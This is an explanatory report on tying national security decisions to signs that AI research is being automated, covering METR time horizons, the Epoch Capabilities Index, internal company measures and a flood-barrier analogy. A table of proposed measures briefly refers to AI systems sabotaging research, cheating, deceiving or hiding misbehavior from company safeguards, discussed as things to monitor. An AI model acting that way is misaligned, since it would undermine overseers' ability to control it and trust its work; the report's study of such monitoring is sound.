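# Automation of AI research as a trigger for changing national security posture

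## What it means to tie security policy to signs of automated AI research

A government's national security posture is its standing choices about readiness, legal authority, spending and conduct toward rivals. Governments mostly change these choices slowly, through budgets, laws and strategy reviews. Automation of AI research, which means using AI to do the work that improves AI systems, could make AI advance much faster than these choices change. A government can prepare by deciding in advance which observation would change its posture, who would order the change and what they would then do. This arrangement is called a trigger. Planners developed the method first for the US Army and later for flood defense.

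Ordinary security planning suits gradual change. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND report for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) noted that decisions in the Army's planning system took effect no sooner than two years out, because planning did not affect the budget before then. A lag that long does little harm if AI systems improve steadily, but it could do great harm if AI began to speed up its own development, because a government might still be preparing for one generation of systems when a much stronger one arrived.

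*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. It describes two dangers. One is that people understand and control less of the research as AI takes over more of it. The other is that faster progress leaves everyone less time to notice a new capability and respond. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so an acceleration could begin out of public sight, which is why the report warns of "major strategic surprise".

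Acting on a mistaken reading also does harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that slowing AI down could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI investment will make up as much as 2.5 percent of US output in 2027, so a decision that hurt the leading companies would probably affect the whole economy. If a trigger fires when the feared acceleration is not coming, the government may find it harder to convince people of its next warning. A government without a plan can overreact too. IFP expects that if serious harms appear, politicians under public pressure may resort to crude measures such as a ban on AI data centers.

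### The feedback loop

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its better-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

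The premises support only the conclusion that a machine "could design even better machines". For an explosion, each new machine must be enough better at design to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next improvement. Progress must also be limited by design, rather than by the supply of chips and electricity or the time that experiments take. The 1959 version is less demanding than the 1965 one in another respect, because the machine needs to be good only at designing machines. An AI system that was strong at AI research and weak elsewhere would meet that condition.

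Present-day accounts start earlier in the process, with AI that does only some of the work. The sequence that Toner and colleagues describe runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers use their best current model for part of their work, such as writing code or filtering training data.
2. They get more done, so the next model arrives sooner or is more capable than it would have been.
3. The new model can do tasks that used to need a person, and the researchers hand those tasks over.
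4. After enough rounds, AI drives the whole process, and the number of researchers and the hours they can work no longer limit its speed.
5. If no other bottleneck takes hold, capabilities grow very quickly.

AI companies already delegate work to their models, and they delegate more with each generation. It is much harder to establish how much this has sped up overall progress. Full automation and the rapid growth that might follow are forecasts.

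### From assistance to full automation

"Automated AI research" covers very different situations, and much disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind. At the modest end, AI assists a researcher who remains in charge. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research engineers, who write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs, and research scientists, who propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing power. At the time of the 2025 workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. One successful researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

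By late 2026, AI companies were delegating more of their research to AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test their own ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

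At the highest level of automation, AI runs the whole research process without needing human intervention. The institute notes that people often call this recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies that warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

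Toner and colleagues decline to draw a sharp line between AI that helps a researcher and AI that replaces one, because real projects mix the two. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, addresses the same difficulty. It examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Automation will probably have no clear start date, so a government has to choose a point on a continuous scale and defend that choice.

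People also interpret the same facts differently. Some see today's tools as the start of Good's loop. Others compare them to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers faster without setting off an intelligence explosion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the concept speculative and discusses talk of an intelligence explosion alongside Anthropic's plans to go public. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. This disagreement is a reason to want a trigger, because people who disagree about whether an acceleration is coming may still be able to agree on what to do if a measurement reaches a given value. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will make such compromises possible.

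### Where signposts and triggers come from

RAND developed assumption-based planning for an Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been planning for a likely future extrapolated from trends, but after the Soviet empire collapsed, even short-range trends lost much of their value. Dewar and colleagues proposed starting with the assumptions underneath an existing plan. Planners list the important assumptions, work out which could fail within the planning period, and choose signposts that would warn of a failure. They then look for "shaping" actions that influence whether an assumption fails and "hedging" actions that prepare the organization in case it does. In AI policy, the assumption at risk is that AI systems will keep improving by about the same amount each year.

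The 1993 definition of a signpost is an "event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an ...". To count as clear, the indication has to be unambiguous, and it has to be genuine, since an adversary may fake it. A rival's demonstration of a new weapon technology comes close to this standard, because the evidence is visible and planners know roughly how long it takes to get from a demonstration to a weapon in the field. Other changes are harder to identify. RAND's planners imagined a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main keeper of the peace, but they could not name any single event that would prove this had happened. One UN intervention would not be enough, and neither would three out of four. Signs of automated AI research are somewhat ambiguous because they build up gradually, and somewhat hard to trust because they come largely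 from companies with an interest in how they look.

The RAND report also gives a test for whether an action can wait. If there will be warning that the assumption is failing, the action can wait as long as the warning leaves enough time to carry it out. If there will be no warning, the action can wait only if it would still be useful if started after the failure. Otherwise, the planner should consider acting in the near term. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, his 2002 book on the method, Dewar tied signposts more closely to decisions, writing that management has to act or plan again when one is detected.

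Water planners turned the RAND method into something closer to a timetable. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines a descendant of that method with maps of alternative sequences of action, and applies the result to the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. It defines a trigger as the critical value of a signpost beyond which planners should take further action. It also uses the term "adaptation tipping point" for the condition under which a measure, such as a dike of a given height, no longer meets its objective. Planners can work with an approximate date for a tipping point, such as "within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest".

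*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) works backwards from the tipping point. Subtracting the lead time for studying, preparing and building the next measure from the date of the tipping point gives the latest date for a decision. A useful signal has to come before that date. It also has to be measurable, reliable enough to avoid both false and missed alarms, and convincing to the people who must act on it.

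None of this proves that the approach works. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that even following one plan for years shows little unless a competing plan runs alongside it.

### A flood barrier as an example

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that protects much of London from storm tides. Because sea levels are rising, the Environment Agency expects the barrier to stop providing the required protection in 2070, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. A replacement or upgrade takes many years to design and build, so the agency plans to choose among seven options by 2040. A trigger for AI also combines a point at which current protections stop being adequate, the time needed to prepare new ones, and a deadline for choosing among them.

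| Term | Meaning for AI policy | Counterpart on the Thames |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | An observable measure or event that bears on whether AI progress is accelerating | Sea level and projections of its rise |
| Threshold | The value of a sign at which someone has said that something must follow | In effect, a projection that the barrier will fall short within 30 years |
| Trigger | A threshold joined to a named decision-maker and a named action | At that point the Environment Agency chooses an option and has it built |
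| Warning time | The time between the moment a sign becomes observable and the moment its consequence arrives | From the first usable projection to 2070 |
| Response time | The time needed to measure, disclose, decide and carry out a response | Monitoring and decision, then about 30 years of approval, design and construction |

Waiting for a sign is safe only if the warning time is at least as long as the response time. On the Thames, for example, if new flood defences are needed by 2070 and take 30 years to plan and build, work must start by 2040.

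Both the date the replacement is needed and the time the work takes can change. The Environment Agency originally meant to decide by 2050, but *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that it brought the date forward ten years to leave enough time for planning and approval. The response had turned out to be slower than the first plan allowed. In August 2026 the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* reported, citing the Financial Times, that government officials expected to need the replacement between 2050 and 2060. If they are right and the work still takes 30 years, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, so it may already be late. Monitoring also takes time. The agency checks its indicators of change every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

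AI is a harder case than London, which has decades of warning and a publicly known sea level. Outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, as Toner and colleagues found, and the warning time could be months. Haasnoot and colleagues write in their 2018 paper that abrupt changes are also less likely to give any signal.

### Signs and responses for AI

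Most proposals for detecting an acceleration rely on one of three kinds of sign. The first is the length of tasks a model can complete, usually expressed as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. The second is how much AI speeds up AI research by doing part of the work. The third is a sudden jump in capability, such as the one in cybersecurity that IFP attributes to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. AI's contribution to research is closest to the cause of an acceleration and could give the earliest warning, but most of the evidence is internal to the companies. A jump in what a released model can do is public and hard to dismiss, but it becomes visible only after the more capable system exists.

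Governments could respond in three broad ways. They could move to an emergency footing, temporarily using special authority, staff and money to deal with an AI crisis. They could seek agreement with rivals to slow or limit the research. Or they could use coercion against a rival's AI program, through threats, economic restrictions, sabotage or force. A government can order an emergency footing by itself, but an agreement also depends on how fast the other side moves, and coercion invites retaliation. These responses take different amounts of time, so a threshold that leaves enough time for one may come too late for another.

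As of December 2026, AI does a large and growing share of the research work at leading companies, while people still choose the direction of that research. According to Salvaggio, the evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development, and in September the heads of several rival companies called for a slowdown. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* has since urged Congress to act.

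## Reading public measures: task length and sudden jumps in capability

Two public measures let outsiders follow AI progress without a company's permission. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A government could write either measure into a trigger, but both have errors equivalent to months of progress, and both mainly cover models that companies have already released.

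### How METR estimates a time horizon

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, though people often take it to mean how long the model can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. A computer can score every task.

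METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt cannot distort much. For 21 tasks they had no human timings, so they used researchers' estimates.

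Next, each model attempts every task several times: eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task produces a score instead, METR sets the pass mark at the level that people reached. The researchers then fit a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

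Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is h × exp(−1.386/β), where 1.386 is ln(0.8/0.2). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly four and a half to seven hours.

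Finally, the researchers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### The doubling time, from seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The pace already seemed to be picking up, because the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at around 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

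METR revised its task suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. On the revised suite, time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, gave the same doubling time and found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The November figure therefore looks like a continuation of the fast pace already visible in January. An acceleration would show up as a shorter doubling time.

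The doubling time converts a distance in task length into a date:

months to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Kwa and colleagues chose one work month, 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees often begin to produce value after about a month, so a model with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge that a job requires. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that takes about 9.5 months and reaches the milestone in September 2027. At the older rate of one every seven months, it takes about 18 months and reaches it around June 2028. In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues gave a central estimate of mid-2029 but noted that 2027 was more likely if the faster recent trend continued.

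This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that 27 hours is the right place to start.

### How far off a reading can be

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the top of that interval is more than nine months of progress beyond the bottom. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

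The interval was so wide because the suite was close to saturation, meaning the best models could do nearly everything in it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that, for most of them, researchers had guessed rather than measured how long a human would take. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

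Errors in the human timings also affect the measured horizons. METR's original analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed considerably more. The table converts these errors and two choices of definition into months of progress.

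| Source of difference | Size | Months of progress, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 9.7 from bottom to top |
| Interval for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by Cotra | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13.1 from bottom to top |
| Systematic error in human times, from ErnestScribbler | Factor of 2.3 either way | 4.3 either way |
| Counting failed human attempts, from ErnestScribbler | Horizons 28–47% longer | 1.3 to 2.0 |
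| 80% reliability instead of 50%, from Kwa and colleagues | Horizons 4 to 6 times shorter | 7.2 to 9.3 |
| Timing contractors instead of people who maintain the code, from Kwa and colleagues | Times 5 to 18 times longer | 8.4 to 15.0 |

The slope is therefore a better guide than any single reading, if it is based on many models. Cotra's forecasts show how a slope based on only two can mislead. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after that model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Those two readings imply a doubling every two months, but the best public models in November had reached 27 hours, close to her original prediction.

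The November tasks were new, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, a 3.6-month doubling time would have raised it to more than 70 hours by late November. Either the February estimate was too high or the new tasks are harder for their length. A 24-hour threshold could mean quite different levels of capability on the two suites, so a trigger has to specify the suite as well as the number.

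Different kinds of coding task can also produce very different results. In April 2026, when METR's main suite could barely measure beyond 16 hours, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a project METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, presented evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The doubling time also varies between tests. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, half of what they found with their own tasks over a similar period. They suspected that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates for the easiest tasks were too low.

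METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and sometimes much longer. It skips some releases, and it publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, when the developer may already have been using it internally for months.

### Clean tests and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects this reading. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR compares a model to a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

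The strength of METR's case depends on whether making tasks more realistic changes only how well models do or also how fast they improve. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If this pattern holds generally, a time horizon overstates what AI can do today but still tracks how fast it is improving.

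Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes both the level and the slope of METR's trend. He compares extrapolations of that trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the best models of September 2026, he reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

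Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement was 27 hours at 50% reliability, which suggests roughly four and a half to seven hours at 80%, still more than 20 times OpenAI's figure. Another part may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. When METR tried models on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the models performed about as the contractors' times predicted. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes might therefore take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. If the companies measured their tasks in insiders' time, this would explain much of the remaining difference in level. It would not explain the slower growth, which is the more serious challenge to METR's measure as a sign of acceleration. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence against a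 trend of several years, but it comes from the kind of work that a trigger concerns.

The November update partly addressed the objection by including tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the failure there suggests that AI can have a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks and still be unable to do some of the research at all.

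Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two that topped Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR says its choice of a 50% success rate hardly affects the trend in task length, though a model that fails half the time may seem a poor basis for a national decision. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% reliability, compared with 207 days at 50%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

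The difference matters more when choosing where to set a threshold. When a computer can check the answer, as with a speed improvement to a program, a lab can run a model several times and keep the attempt that works. With a 50% chance each time, three independent attempts would succeed at least once in 87.5% of cases. But real attempts are not independent. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate on these tasks only to about two thirds. When nobody can easily check the answer, as with a choice of research direction, retries help even less, and the 80% horizon is a safer guide to what a lab can delegate.

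### A scale without equal units

A claim that AI progress is accelerating compares the sizes of two improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure supports such a comparison. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether one point on a benchmark is the same increase in capability at the top as at the bottom. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

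Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty does not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR's chart assumes. He reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without making that assumption. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose nearly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Rapid progress through the easy range could look like an acceleration even if the models' underlying ability was improving no faster than before.

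METR measures task length in human working time, which has a meaning outside the test. An exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots toward infinity. This shows that the trend was regular in human hours, but not that each doubling is an equal step in capability. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do anything a person can would technically have an infinite time horizon, so the curve would have to bend upward at some point even if the underlying research continued at its old pace.

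Lewis's objection weakens a threshold less than an acceleration factor. A threshold such as "a model completes half of a named set of month-long tasks" only requires passing one fixed test, while the claim that progress has doubled requires a measure with equal units. A trigger based on a public measure is therefore easier to defend as a threshold.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the size of a jump

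The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it depends less on any single test. Epoch AI found in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To check whether a new record is a jump, an analyst can multiply that rate by the time since the previous record and subtract the result from the gain, which leaves the amount by which the gain exceeds the trend.

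Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November 2026. The five-point gain equals about 4.3 months of progress at the usual rate. If the two records were set two months apart, for example, the trend would account for 2.3 points, leaving 2.7 unexplained. Epoch AI judged that the new score beat the earlier trend. By 17 November it had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record, so the advance did not depend on one company's model.

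An excess of two or three points is close to the smallest the index can show. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put that model's score at 166, not 169, presumably because Epoch AI later re-estimated the scale as more results came in. Measured from 166, the gain to 174 would be eight points, or almost seven months of progress at the trend rate. The definition of a trigger based on a jump therefore has to specify which edition of the index counts and whether a later correction can cancel the trigger.

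A model can also have the highest overall score without leading in the skill that matters most. When Lee wrote, GPT-6 Astra held the overall record because of its record score in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. For a government concerned about automated AI research, the software engineering score is probably the more useful measure.

### Rival explanations of the Mythos Preview jump

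Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the jump in cybersecurity that the Institute for Progress describes, shows how hard it is to interpret a jump in capability. METR's chart puts its task length at 16 hours, up from 12 for Opus 4.6. That gain equals only about six weeks of progress at the trend rate, because the test suite lacked tasks long enough to measure a larger one. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index shows a much clearer rise.

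A larger training run is one explanation for a sudden jump in scores. If Anthropic trained Mythos at a greater scale than its earlier Opus models, scores would rise once and then continue at the old rate from a higher level. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models' scores alone are consistent with this explanation, though he never found it convincing. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because their scores continue to climb faster than the old rate.

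Capability may also have both jumped and begun to rise faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's plot of Anthropic's data in several ways, including one with a line through the largest model family at each date. A step up at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper fitted well. dprkay suspects that Anthropic then sped up somewhat by using the model in its own research, but expects a delay before the effect appears. The interpretation depends partly on a guess about which unnamed internal models belong to the Mythos family.

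Changes in training could also produce a rise. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward for success, has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Spending more on it can raise scores quickly for a while even if AI has not made researchers any faster, though it does not always do so. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025, but found by August that it had produced no very large jumps.

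These explanations call for different responses. A one-off step gives a government a stronger model to deal with but doesn't change its timetable, while a steeper slope shortens every later deadline. Telling them apart requires waiting for more models, which uses up warning time. If the rate doubles after a jump, from 14 points a year to 28, the fast and slow lines move apart by about 1.2 points a month. After three months the gap is 3.5 points, about as large as the change in GPT-6 Astra's score between editions of the index. After six months it is 7 points, which is hard to dismiss.

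### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

Governments do sometimes react to a single result much faster than this. On 5 December 2026 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each had been testing unreleased models and had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had told the US government before telling the public. Both also brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own switch to post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

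The US National Security Agency had already, on 2 December, urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). US officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency saw no immediate threat, and the companies said the public was in no immediate danger.

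The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so independent cryptographers could not judge how practical an attack would be. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin's price still fell sharply. Because the companies first briefed officials privately, the public dates show only when the government's response became visible, not how long it took to decide.

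A second set of results that week added to the confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had openly published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack described in the papers did not break the US standards. On 3 December the US standards agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in them. Someone who confused the two discoveries might have concluded that the replacement standards were the vulnerable ones and delayed switching to them, when the National Security Agency wanted the switch to happen faster.

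No government announced a change in posture when Fable 5.2 set its record of 174 in November, or when GPT-6 Astra set the previous record. A score on the index does not identify anything in danger, and no official has a duty to act on it. The cryptographic weaknesses, by contrast, threatened particular systems, specialists inside government could check them, and a replacement was ready. The National Security Agency only had to ask for an existing plan to go faster. Its advice dealt with encryption and did not cover AI research. A discovery of this kind can prove that a dangerous capability exists without showing whether the next one is two years or two months away.

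## Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside the companies

A public test score measures a finished model, often months after its developer began using it. The score does not show whether the improvement came from AI doing research or from more people, more chips or better training methods. The companies hold the evidence on how capable their newest models are and why they improved, in their budgets, computing logs and test scores for unreleased models. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the speed-up of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They think the companies are best placed to track it but may be reluctant to share their findings because of competition, possible regulation and harm to their reputations.

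### Fourteen candidate measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed fourteen measures. Some track how far companies have automated their research, and others track how automation affects AI progress and human oversight. The table groups them by what they measure.

| Kind | Measure | What it would show | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do parts of the research | Companies and outside testers |
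| Ability | Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Whoever runs the trial |
| Activity | Staff surveys on AI use and speed-ups | Where researchers find AI useful | Companies |
| Activity | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps to choose training runs or divide up computing power | Companies |
| Activity | Researchers' time use | Whether people have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Companies, once they install tracking software |
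| Activity | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the same research | Companies; outsiders can estimate numbers from sites such as LinkedIn |
| Activity | Distribution of computing power | Whether more of it goes to running AI inside the company | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates |
| Activity | Capital share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from researchers to computing | Companies |
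| Activity | AI permission lists | Which actions AI may take without human approval | Companies |
| Effect | Compute efficiency | How much less computing a given performance needs each year | Companies; outsiders can calculate part of it from existing results |
| Oversight | Staged sabotage by an AI under instructions | How often the company's safeguards catch it | Companies |
| Oversight | Misalignment tests | How readily a model cheats or deceives | Companies and outside testers |
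| Oversight | Defects in AI-made work | How many errors get past review | Companies |
| Oversight | Subversion incidents | How often AI has tried to sabotage real research or hide misbehavior | Companies |

Only compute efficiency tracks the rate of AI progress directly. If a model can reach a fixed benchmark score with half the computing power it took a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. Comparing the yearly gains in two periods gives an acceleration factor, which is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier one:

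acceleration factor = ln(yearly gain now) / ln(yearly gain in the earlier period)

Suppose a company's efficiency used to triple each year and now grows ninefold each year. Since 3 × 3 = 9, the company is making two years' progress in one, and the formula gives 2.

Efficiency can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Better data would raise it, and so would larger training runs, because some improvements raise efficiency more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at one scale and 26 times more efficient at a scale thirty times larger. A company that only trained bigger models could therefore appear to have sped up its research.

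The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget and hires nobody, the share rises to 86%. This might mean that AI has taken over work from people, or only that the company paid for a larger training run. How the company divides its computing power helps to distinguish these cases, because automation should shift more of it to running models for the company's own researchers.

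How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, running experiments, prompting an AI and reviewing its output. A steady shift from writing code and running experiments to prompting AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation, though a change in company priorities could explain part of it.

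Headcount is harder to interpret. A fall would suggest that AI had replaced some researchers. But as long as a few essential tasks still need people, AI makes each person more valuable, and companies may hire more. Headcount could therefore keep rising through most of the period that a government wants to detect.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting of the capital share, the distribution of computing power, subversion incidents and AI's role in high-stakes decisions, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company pulling ahead. If one of five equally weighted companies doubled its rate of progress and the others didn't change, the industry average would rise by only 20%.

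### From lines of code to research

Most figures that companies publish describe activity. Anthropic has reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, according to Tom's Hardware. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic found that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. The company concedes that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality.

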